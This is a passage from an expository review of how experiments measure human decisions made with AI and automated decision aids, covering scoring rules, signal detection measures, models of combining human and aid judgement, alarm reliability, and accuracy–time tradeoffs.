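Whether the judges decided better with the aid depended on how heavily the researchers penalised bail itself, a crime committed after bail, and bail that turned out to be unnecessary. The more heavily they penalised bail, the more the results favoured the aid, because judges who saw its advice released more people. Researchers who simply count correct decisions also set these penalties, usually without stating them.

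### Good decisions that turn out wrong

Even a perfect key doesn't show whether each decision was sensible when the person made it. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 two-option cases. A participant knows this, but she can't tell from the cases or her own knowledge which ten recommendations are wrong. Her best policy is to follow every recommendation, which scores 90. The ten decisions counted as errors were as sound as the other 90.

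If she overrides one recommendation on a whim, she has a 90% chance of losing a correct decision and a 10% chance of gaining one, so her expected score falls to 89.2. But if 100 people each do this, about ten will score 91 and beat everyone who followed the best policy. A researcher who looked only at individual scores might conclude that those ten were good at spotting the aid's errors.

Measures of reliance can mislead in the same way. The participant who follows all the advice has an over-reliance of 100% by Ma and colleagues' definition, but she could not have reduced it without expecting to lose more correct decisions than she gained. Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark avoids this problem because it compares her with someone who has the same information.

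*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) uses the example of someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain. This isn't a bad decision even if the day stays dry. Researchers should judge it by the forecast and by how much the person minds getting wet or carrying an umbrella.

Luck tends to even out over many decisions, so average scores can rank policies correctly even though the key misclassifies many individual decisions. If thousands of people used each policy in the example, those who followed all the advice would have the higher average. But a participant who scores 90 has not necessarily made ten avoidable mistakes.

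### When researchers can blame the participant

Hullman and colleagues turn this distinction into a requirement for experiments. Their argument has five steps:

1. To call a decision flawed, researchers need a standard for the best decision.
2. When the right answer is uncertain, the best decision is the one with the highest expected score given the available information.
3. Which decision that is depends on how likely each answer is and on the scoring rule, which sets what each combination of decision and outcome is worth.
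4. Participants can find the best decision only if the study gives them enough information about both.
5. Without that information, they have to guess, and different people may in effect be solving different problems.

Researchers can attribute a low score to bias or poor judgement only if participants had enough information for someone who reasoned perfectly to find the best decision. Researchers need not expect anyone to find it every time.

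Telling participants how accurate the aid is may not be enough. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people use an aid that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. Participants learn that the aid is 80% accurate but not how many flights are delayed. Suppose the aid is right on 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Delayed flights per 100 | Delay warnings | Warnings that are right | Best response to a warning |
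|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 8 (31%) | Book anyway |
| 50 | 50 | 40 (80%) | Don't book |

A participant who knows only the 80% figure cannot tell which row applies. If she follows every warning when delays are rare, her mistake may come from a reasonable guess about how common delays are rather than too much trust in the aid.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021 to see how often experiments meet their requirement. The argument applied to 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, and three of those did so only in some versions of the experiment. Another 25 did not, and four did not report enough detail to tell.

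These figures involve some judgement. Two of the researchers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so in most cases one person decided whether the information was sufficient. The studies are also several years old. But even if all four unclear studies met the standard, most of the 39 would still not meet it.

### What a score shows without assigning blame

One reply is that a score still describes results. If researchers randomly give some people an aid and those people decide more cases correctly, the aid raised the score, regardless of what the participants knew. Hullman and colleagues accept this and object only to the further claim that people without the aid decided badly. A hospital choosing between two displays may not need that claim, but a researcher who says that explanations cause over-reliance does.

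Critics could also object that people outside the laboratory rarely receive a list of probabilities and a scoring rule. A doctor is supposed to know roughly how common a disease is, and an experiment that supplies the figure doesn't test that knowledge. Hullman and colleagues answer that an experiment without the figure also tests whether the doctor's expectations match the cases the researchers chose. If a much larger share of patients are sick in the study than in her clinic, her experience will mislead her.

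They suggest including participants' own knowledge in the analysis. Researchers can ask for an unaided answer first and then treat the task as a choice between that answer and the aid's, as Guo and colleagues did. Experts can then use what they know, but researchers still have to tell them how the study scores their decisions.

### How pay and instructions change the goal

Participants may pursue a different goal from the one the researchers score. In the income experiment by Ma and colleagues, participants who followed all the advice scored 15, too low for the one-dollar bonus. A score of 10 paid the same as 15, so someone who cared only about the bonus had nothing to lose by overriding the aid. Those overrides might lower the average score, even though they were the participant's only chance of earning the bonus.

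Under a flat payment, every answer earns the same amount, so a participant who wants to finish quickly does best by copying the aid. Researchers may call this over-reliance, but she has saved effort without losing any pay. Hullman and colleagues surveyed 39 studies, of which 14 paid a flat rate. Only seven of the 39 are known to have used the same rule to pay participants as to analyse their decisions.

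The two rules can require opposite decisions. In one version of the flight example, the payments are as follows.

| | Flight is punctual | Flight is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | Gain $0.50 | Lose $1.00 |
| Don't book | Lose $0.50 | Gain $0.80 |

With these payments, a participant should refuse any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. If the researchers count correct decisions instead, she should refuse only flights with more than a 50% chance. Suppose a flight has a 40% chance of delay. She can expect to lose 10 cents by booking it but gain 2 cents by refusing, so she refuses. Researchers who count correct decisions will mark her refusal wrong whenever the flight is on time, which is 60% of the time, even though it was the best response to the payments.

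Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people see election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election. The researchers don't count the participants' votes in the simulation, but the instructions leave this unclear. People who assume their vote counts will behave differently from those who don't, and neither group is making worse use of the forecast.

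The simplest remedy is to explain the scoring rule to participants, pay them by it and use it in the analysis. Researchers can also ask participants how likely each answer is and reward them in a way that makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose a participant thinks a delay is 70% likely, and the penalty is the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a delay and 0 otherwise. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Once researchers know what participants believe, they can work out which decision those beliefs support under any scoring rule.

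Money may have little effect if careful work earns only a few cents more than guessing. Participants can also have goals that the payment rule doesn't reward. Almog's freelancers used less of the AI's advice when a recruitment specialist could see how often they switched, and their scores fell. If they expected the specialist to think less of workers who depended on AI, giving up a few correct answers may have been a sensible way to compete for the next job.

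## False alarms, misses and time: what a single count leaves out

The score gives every error the same weight, which produces odd results when one kind of case is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show disease. One reader says "healthy" every time without looking and gets 950 right. Another detects disease in 80% of the scans that show it, wrongly reports it in 10% of the healthy scans, and gets 895 right.

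| | Always says "healthy" | Reads the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found (hits) | 0 | 40 |
| Disease missed (misses) | 50 | 10 |
| Healthy scans called diseased (false alarms) | 0 | 95 |
| Healthy scans called healthy (correct rejections) | 950 | 855 |
| Score | 95.0% | 89.5% |

The first reader wins by 55 scans and is no use to any of the 50 patients. Two rates, one for each kind of case, make the difference visible:

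hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)

The second reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and the first has 0% for both. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity". They use "specificity" for the share of healthy cases that readers correctly identify as healthy. Signal detection theory, described below, uses "sensitivity" to mean something else.

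The score is an average of the results on the two kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is. An aid can therefore raise the score in one set of cases and lower it in another, even if people use it the same way in both. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of radiologists looking for bulging arteries in the brain, an AI raised inexperienced readers' hit rate from 69% to 100%. Their false alarm rate rose from 19% to 34%, though that change was not statistically significant. These rates would raise the score from 75% to 83% if half the patients had an aneurysm, but lower it from 80% to 68% if only 5% had one.

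### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory uses separate measures for how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily she gives one of the two answers. It assumes that each scan gives the reader an impression of how suspicious it looks. Diseased scans look more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reader sets a threshold and reports disease whenever her impression exceeds it.

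Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them. Researchers calculate both from the two rates:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The second reader's *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her *c* is −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. A *d′* of 0 would mean she cannot tell scans with disease from scans without it. A positive *c* means she needs somewhat more evidence than an unbiased reader to report disease, and a negative *c* means she needs less.

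Neither measure can be calculated for the reader who always says "healthy", because z(0%) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four counts, but that would give him a *d′* of 0.94 even though he never looked at a scan. The added half case raises his hit rate, which is based on 50 diseased scans, much more than his false alarm rate, which is based on 950 healthy ones. The raw rates are a safer guide, since anyone whose hit rate equals his false alarm rate is not telling diseased scans from healthy ones.

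The second reader could beat him on the score just by reporting disease less often, without getting any better at reading scans.

| Threshold (*c*) | Disease found | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 of 50 | 137 | 856 |
| 0.22 | 40 of 50 | 95 | 895 |
| 1.39 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 962 |

Her *d′* is 2.12 in every row. The last row shows the highest score she can reach with that *d′*, and in that row 31 patients go undiagnosed.

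### Weighting errors by their cost

Researchers can replace the count with a sum that gives each kind of error its own weight:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

If misses and false alarms count equally, the reader who always says "healthy" has an error total of 50 and the one who reads the scans has 105. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 1,000 and 295. The second reader makes 40 fewer misses and 95 more false alarms, so her total is lower whenever a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

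The costs also determine where the threshold should be. If *p* is the share of cases with disease, the best threshold is:

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss] ÷ *d′*

The second reader's threshold of 0.22 is ideal if a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. A colleague with the same *d′* and a higher threshold may mind false alarms more. It would be wrong to call either reader biased in the everyday sense unless the study had told them how bad each kind of error is. The blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) similarly distinguishes failing to extract the information in a display from failing to choose the best action under the scoring rule.

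Putting a number on a missed disease is hard, and people will disagree about how large it should be. One solution is to report the weighted total of errors for a range of weights and show where the ranking changes. Another is to fix the highest acceptable false alarm rate and compare hit rates at that level, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* lists both this criterion and Bayes risk (expected loss) among the traditional measures of a decision rule.

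### How advice moves the threshold

An aid that only labels a scan "disease" or "healthy" should change how much further evidence a person needs to diagnose disease, though it doesn't make the scan clearer. Robinson and Sorkin built the contingent criterion model on this idea in 1985. In the model, the person uses a higher threshold when the aid's label is "healthy" than when it is "disease", but otherwise judges each scan as she would alone.

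The ideal size of the shift depends on how far she can trust the recommendation and how well she can judge for herself. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formula for errors of equal cost:

*c* after the advice = ln[(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*] ÷ *d′*

Here *q* is the probability of disease given the aid's recommendation. Suppose that half the scans show disease, the aid is right on 93% of both diseased and healthy scans, and the person has a *d′* of 2. When the recommendation is "disease", *q* is 0.93 and her threshold should drop to about −1.3; when it is "healthy", her threshold should rise to about 1.3. With these thresholds she overrides about 38% of the aid's wrong recommendations and only 1% of its right ones. She is then right on about 95% of scans, compared with 84% for her alone and 93% for the aid alone.

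The theory's terms also have a second use, which readers can confuse with this one. In *Beyond AI advice*, a "hit" is accepting right advice after an initial disagreement, and a "false alarm" is accepting wrong advice. A *d′* calculated from these two rates measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, but doesn't directly measure how well they can read a scan.

### Seven models of an aided decision

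In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's actual performance with an aid to seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the aid's. Participants saw images made of blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. The task was hard because the split was 52% to 48%. In three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 people, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after each image whether the answer was correct. The aid gave its answer before each image appeared. It was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told participants how accurate it was.

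Three of the models have short formulas. In optimal weighting, the aid shares the strength of its evidence, and the person averages it with her own, giving more weight to whichever of them is more sensitive:

*d′* together = √(*d′* of the person² + *d′* of the aid²)

In the coin-flip model, the person settles every disagreement with the aid at random:

hit rate together = 0.5 × (person's hit rate + aid's hit rate)

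In probability matching, she sides with the aid in a share of disagreements equal to its accuracy, *R*:

hit rate together = *R* × aid's hit rate + (1 − *R*) × person's hit rate

For the last two models, putting the false alarm rates into the same formula gives the combined false alarm rate, and *d′* is calculated from the two results. The table shows what all seven models give for an unbiased person with a *d′* of 2 and an unbiased aid with a *d′* of 3, which are close to the values in the experiments. The calculations assume the two colours are equally common.

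| Model | How the decision comes about | *d′* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average of both strengths of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 3.61 | 96.4% |
| Uniform weighting | Plain average of both strengths of evidence | 3.54 | 96.1% |
| Contingent criterion, ideal | Threshold shifts by the right amount after each answer | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| No/no | "Blue" only if both say blue | 3.09 | 88.7% |
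| Best decides | The more sensitive party's answer every time | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| Probability matching | The aid's answer in 93% of disagreements | 2.91 | 92.7% |
| Coin flip | The aid's answer in half of disagreements | 2.42 | 88.7% |

The no/no rule and the coin flip have the same score but lead to different errors. Someone who flips a coin gets about 11% of the images of each colour wrong. Someone who follows the no/no rule calls only 1% of the orange images blue, but calls 21% of the blue ones orange. If orange stood for disease, most hospitals would prefer the no/no rule's errors.

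Across the three experiments together, participants' sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.54 higher with the aid than without it. Their aided sensitivity was 0.29 below the best-decides model, 0.11 below the probability-matching model and 0.27 above the coin-flip model. The last two are the least efficient models. Most participants would have done better if they had copied the aid every time.

In the first and third experiments, participants saw the aid's answer along with a number that showed how strong its evidence was. They did not do measurably better than participants in the second experiment, who saw only the answer. Participants in the third experiment also won or lost five points for each decision, but this made no measurable difference either.

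Participants seem to have gone wrong by shifting their thresholds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. After an "orange" judgment from the aid, the ideal threshold was −1.19 on average, and participants moved theirs to −0.54. After a "blue" judgment, the ideal was 1.19 and they moved to 0.60. Probability matching predicts much larger shifts, so participants were probably not using that strategy. The probability matching model still forecasts their sensitivity fairly well, and Bartlett and McCarley recommend it to designers as a rough guide.

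Another explanation fits the data about equally well. People may leave their threshold alone and defer to the aid at random in some of their disagreements. They would then override the aid just as often when they are unsure as when their own evidence is strong, whereas people who shift their threshold override it mainly when their evidence is strong. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested both explanations on easier and harder versions of a task with numerical readings. The best fit was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their threshold too little and sometimes just defer.

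More realistic tasks have given similar results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage with a 93% accurate aid, and their results came closest to the coin-flip model. Changing when the advice appeared or how common the knives were made little difference. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, had people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. Across five experiments, people helped by a simulated face recognition system never performed as well as the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data and again found that the least efficient models came closest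 to people's results.

### What the models assume

These comparisons depend on three assumptions. The first is that the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread. If diseased scans vary more than healthy ones, *d′* changes when the threshold moves, even though the person sees equally well. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to rate how suspicious each case looks, then plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under that curve is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, this area rose from 0.921 to 0.953 when six radiologists used an AI, although their hit rate and false alarm rate at the threshold they used did not change significantly.

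The models also treat the errors of the person and the aid as independent. This was true in the dot experiments because a computer drew the aid's evidence at random, but people and real aids often make the same errors. Two equally good detectors with a *d′* of 2 could reach 2.83 together if their evidence were independent, but only 2.31 if it had a correlation of 0.5. When errors are shared, a benchmark that assumes independence makes people look less efficient than they are.

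Finally, the models assume that people look as carefully with the aid as without it. If participants only glance at the image because the aid has already answered, their own *d′* will be lower. The analysis would then attribute the poorer performance caused by inattention to how they combined their judgement with the aid's.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that a person can gain from an aid with two possible answers. They concluded that even when their judgments are combined perfectly, the person and the aid together often do little better than the better detector alone. They also found that performance can drop sharply when people give the aid the wrong weight.

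### Why efficiency looks better with a worse aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the comparison with aids that were right on 60%, 85% or 96% of cases. The two better aids improved people's sensitivity and the 60% aid did not. But efficiency, meaning how close people came to the ideal combination, was nearly optimal with the 60% aid and poor with the 96% aid.

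The formula for optimal weighting shows why. Take a person with a *d′* of 2 who ignores every aid completely.

| Aid accuracy | *d′* of the aid | Ideal *d′* together | Share of the ideal she reaches by ignoring the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 2.06 | 97% |
| 85% | 2.07 | 2.88 | 69% |
| 96% | 3.50 | 4.03 | 50% |

Her behaviour is the same in all three rows, but ignoring a poor aid barely hurts her performance. Real participants use their aids, though less than they should, so the same effect is smaller for them. High efficiency therefore doesn't mean that people understand an aid well. A hospital that replaced a good aid with a poor one to raise its staff's efficiency would get worse diagnoses.

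*Leaving money on the table* (2026) confirmed the pattern with 127 participants and also examined task difficulty. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most accurate and when the task was hardest, the conditions where they had most to gain from relying on the aid. They seem to adjust too little to both the aid's accuracy and the task's difficulty.

### Two aids with the same accuracy

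Aids have thresholds too. An alarm set to go off at the slightest sign of trouble produces more false alarms, and one with a higher threshold produces more misses, but the aid's accuracy can be the same either way. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested how the choice of threshold affects the people who depend on the alarm.

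In one experiment, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone. They had to reach a series of targets and report on them, look out for small camouflaged objects on the ground, and watch gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm for the failures and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three and gave one false alarm. Wickens and Dixon estimated that such aids stop being useful below about 70% reliability, and both alarms were under that. The researchers told pilots which kind of error to expect but not how often.

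| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time under high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Ground objects spotted under low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Time spent looking at the gauges under low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Under high workload, pilots with either unreliable alarm detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alarm. The alarm prone to false alarms hurt performance more, although it signaled more of the failures. With about ten pilots in each group, the estimate of the gap between 42% and 58% is imprecise, but the gap and the difference in response times were both statistically significant.

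Eye-tracking data help explain the results. The researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is turning to other work while it is silent. False alarms reduced compliance. Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about four seconds in the groups with the perfect and miss-prone alarms, and then spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real. Misses reduced reliance, and pilots with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm.

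That extra watching hurt the pilots' search for ground objects. They detected 61% of them, against 89% without an alarm, though the difference fell just short of significance. A study that scored only the detection of failures would have missed this drop, and one that tested only quiet periods would have missed most of the other effects, because every group detected every failure when workload was low. The main task of reaching and reporting on targets hardly suffered, since pilots protected it by letting their performance on other tasks fall.

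### Accuracy against time

Taking longer is a drawback even when a person has nothing else to do. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each puzzle. Some worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further help. A final group could explore the AI's evidence and uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

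Overall accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between people who saw only the recommendation and people who explored the evidence, but the first group took 28.9 seconds per puzzle and the second took 48.5. At those speeds, a person would decide about 125 puzzles an hour with the recommendation alone and about 74 when exploring the evidence. The scores alone give no reason to prefer either method, so someone who values speed would need the times to see that the plain recommendation suits them better.

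The groups also made different errors. All three displays with a recommendation lowered people's thresholds, so they accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. The display without a recommendation had no significant effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and argue that designers should keep people's standards of evidence stable. But the people working alone were very cautious, with a *c* of about 1.2, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is a harm depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, and the puzzles give no natural way to compare them.

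Advice does not always save time. In the aneurysm study described earlier, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan with the AI, and the overall hit rate rose from 88% to 97%. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, median time rose with an AI's help, from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 for a senior one. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, note that some forms of AI help save time but make people follow more wrong advice, while others take more time but make people follow less of it.

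Measured time also depends on when researchers stop timing. The breast ultrasound study timed each case from its appearance on the screen until the radiologist submitted a decision, which leaves out writing the report and any follow-up after a false alarm. The inexperienced readers in the first aneurysm study saved about 64 seconds per scan with the AI, or almost 18 hours over 1,000 scans. If 50 of those 1,000 patients had an aneurysm, the readers' higher false alarm rate would produce about 140 extra false alarms. If each one took more than about seven and a half minutes to resolve, the AI would save no time overall.

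## How often and where the aid errs in the study

In the recurring example, the researchers arranged the study so that the aid is right on 16 of 20 cases. In actual use, the same aid might be right on 70% or 97% of cases, and it might fail on different kinds of cases. Either difference can change people's scores, even if they decide as carefully as before.

### Three ways to set the aid's accuracy

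Researchers can run a real model on randomly sampled cases, pick cases on which the model reaches a chosen accuracy, or script the advice themselves.

Random sampling keeps the model's own errors, but a small sample may misrepresent how common they are. If a model is right on 80% of all cases and researchers draw 20, the chance that it is right on exactly 16 of them is 22%. In about one draw in six, it is right on fewer than 14 or more than 18. When every participant sees the same 20 cases, an unusually good or bad draw affects all of them. A person who copies all the advice would score 65% if the model were right on 13 of the cases and 95% if it were right on 19.

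Picking cases, as the researchers did in the income and used-car experiments, removes this variation, but they still have to choose which of the model's errors to include. Some researchers also include more errors than the model normally makes, as von Felten and colleagues did. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians treated patients with respiratory failure. The main comparison covered cases where the AI was inaccurate, and some clinicians saw its predictions while others had them withheld. This comparison measures the effect of bad advice, but it can't measure how well clinicians would score in ordinary use, when most of the advice is right.

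With scripted advice, researchers control how many errors the aid makes and where they occur. Suppose the aid is right on 16 of 20 cases. A participant follows 90% of its correct advice, and overrides its wrong advice 75% of the time on easy cases and 25% of the time on hard ones. If all four errors fall on easy cases, she scores 17.4 out of 20 on average. If they all fall on hard cases, she scores 15.4. Her average score differs by ten percentage points even though the aid is 80% accurate in both cases.

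### Projecting a score to another error rate

Researchers can estimate what a participant would score with a more or less accurate aid if they have scored the right and wrong advice separately. If *p* is the aid's accuracy:

score = *p* × (score on right advice) + (1 − *p*) × (score on wrong advice)

Carla and Dan, from the earlier example, each scored 15 of 20. Carla followed almost all the advice, scoring 94% when it was right and 0% when it was wrong. Dan caught every error, scoring 69% when the advice was right and 100% when it was wrong.

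| Aid accuracy | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 84% |
| 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 89% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% | 69% |

Carla and Dan score the same only when the aid is 80% accurate. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the aid's accuracy, Carla's score rises by about nine points and Dan's falls by about three. A researcher who tested them with a 70% accurate aid would conclude that Dan was the better decision-maker, while one who used a 90% accurate aid would conclude that Carla was.

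The same calculation can correct a study that showed people too many errors. If participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations from a model that is normally right 82% of the time, researchers can weight the score on right recommendations by 0.82 and the score on wrong ones by 0.18, instead of weighting each by 0.5.

### People adjust to the errors they meet

Carla and Dan would probably treat advice differently if the aid's accuracy changed, although the projection assumes they wouldn't. After several obvious mistakes from a 50% accurate aid, Carla might start checking its advice. If she then followed 80% of the right advice and overrode half of the wrong advice, she would score 65% instead of the projected 47%. Dan might trust a 95% accurate aid more. If he followed 90% of the right advice and overrode 60% of the wrong advice, he would score about 89% instead of 70%, and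 the gap between them would almost disappear.

Experiments confirm that people adjust how they use an aid. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined results from earlier studies of alarms and similar aids and found that when the aid was more reliable, people acted on its output without checking more often and looked at other information to verify it less often. In Schuler's own experiments, participants searched images for threats while keeping a moving cursor on target, and they changed how they used the aid as they got feedback after each trial. Some of these changes made them less accurate at finding threats, because they checked less in order to give the cursor more attention.

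People may also adjust too little to how often an aid errs. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. At the success rate they had seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well.

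### Experiments that varied the aid's accuracy

Mahoney and Houpt (2019), in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, had students sort bars into long and short ones, as if checking products in a factory. The analysis covered 44 students. Each worked without an aid, with a 95% accurate aid, and with an 80% accurate aid, on both an easy and a hard version of the task. In some blocks they chose the answer themselves after seeing the aid's advice, and in others they could only agree or disagree with it.

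| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| 95% aid, choose an answer | 91.4% | 86.5% |
| 95% aid, agree or disagree | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| 80% aid, choose an answer | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| 80% aid, agree or disagree | 82.7% | 77.5% |

The better aid raised scores by 6 to 14 points. The weaker aid made little difference. On the easy task, it was less accurate than the students were alone, and students who could only agree or disagree with it scored about two points below their unaided level, though the margins of error overlap. On the hard task, the weaker aid was more accurate than the students, but students using it still scored slightly below the aid itself.

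Response times suggest that some students changed their method with the 95% aid. When they only had to agree or disagree, they agreed almost at once, whatever the aid recommended. Mahoney and Houpt saw no clear sign of this with the 80% aid, so projecting from its results would have missed the change.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) used real models instead of scripted advice. They trained three versions of an image classifier for different lengths of time, so that one was less accurate than people, one about equal and one better. The 132 participants sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, with a classifier's help on 192 of them. All three classifiers raised participants' scores, and the more accurate ones raised them more. People who worked with the weakest classifier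 also scored higher than that classifier did.

Several features of that experiment made it easier to use a poor aid well. The display showed how confident the classifier was in each category, participants learned the right answer after every photograph, and people are good at recognising everyday objects. Many real jobs lack at least one of these conditions.

In Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, 18 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the aid gave a simple "danger" or "safe" message, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 70%, 41% and 11% higher than the aid's, respectively. That fits the earlier finding that people come closest to the ideal combination when the aid is poor. But each accuracy level had only six participants, and Zhou excluded a person who scored below the aid, reasoning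 that this person had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. That exclusion makes the remaining group look better compared with the aid.

### Is there a threshold at 70%?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) gave the best-known answer to how accurate an aid must be to be worth having. They synthesized 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance, drawn from 20 studies. In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method and count 16 studies that met its criteria.

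Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a score of 1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it hurt significantly and 0 if it did neither, with scores of 2 and −2 for a few more extreme results. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of events it classified correctly. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), below which an aid was more likely to hurt than to help.

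Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. They replaced the five-step scores with effect sizes, which measure how much an aid helped or hurt and not only whether the result was significant. Their line was:

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The regression line crosses zero effect at 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect sizes. In one flight simulation, an aid with 60% reliability lowered performance by more than two standard deviations, while in a visual search task, an aid with 67% reliability raised it by about three.

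The evidence that poor aids do harm is also narrow. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, in which participants had to fly a simulated aircraft at the same time. Without those two studies, the data would contain no crossing point.

A single threshold is also implausible because how much an aid can help depends on how well people do without it. An aid that is right 70% of the time can help someone who is guessing much more than someone who is right 95% of the time. The weakest classifier in the photograph experiment helped even though people were better than it was, while Mahoney and Houpt's 80% accurate aid, well above the supposed threshold, hardly helped. Bartlett and McCarley's 60% accurate aid did not help either. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning for busy operators with several tasks, but it isn't a safe rule for judging aids in general.

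Measured reliability can depend on what researchers count as a case. Rein and colleagues wanted to apply the threshold to software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Most pairs of aircraft are never near each other, so the software correctly gives no warning about them. Its reliability was above 72% when the researchers counted many of these correct non-warnings, and below 39% when they counted none. One study in their collection used an alarm that was 95% reliable but caught only 40% of the events it was supposed to detect.

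### What people know about the aid's accuracy

Some researchers tell participants how accurate the aid is, some let them discover it, and some do neither. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach in which people took more of an aid's advice when its stated accuracy was higher, and also when they had seen it perform better.

People may not follow an AI aid even when they know how accurate it is. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. A treatment that made them care more about how they looked to others made them follow its recommendations less often, by 4.5 percentage points. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time, and each of these overrides reduced their number of correct decisions by 0.6 on average.

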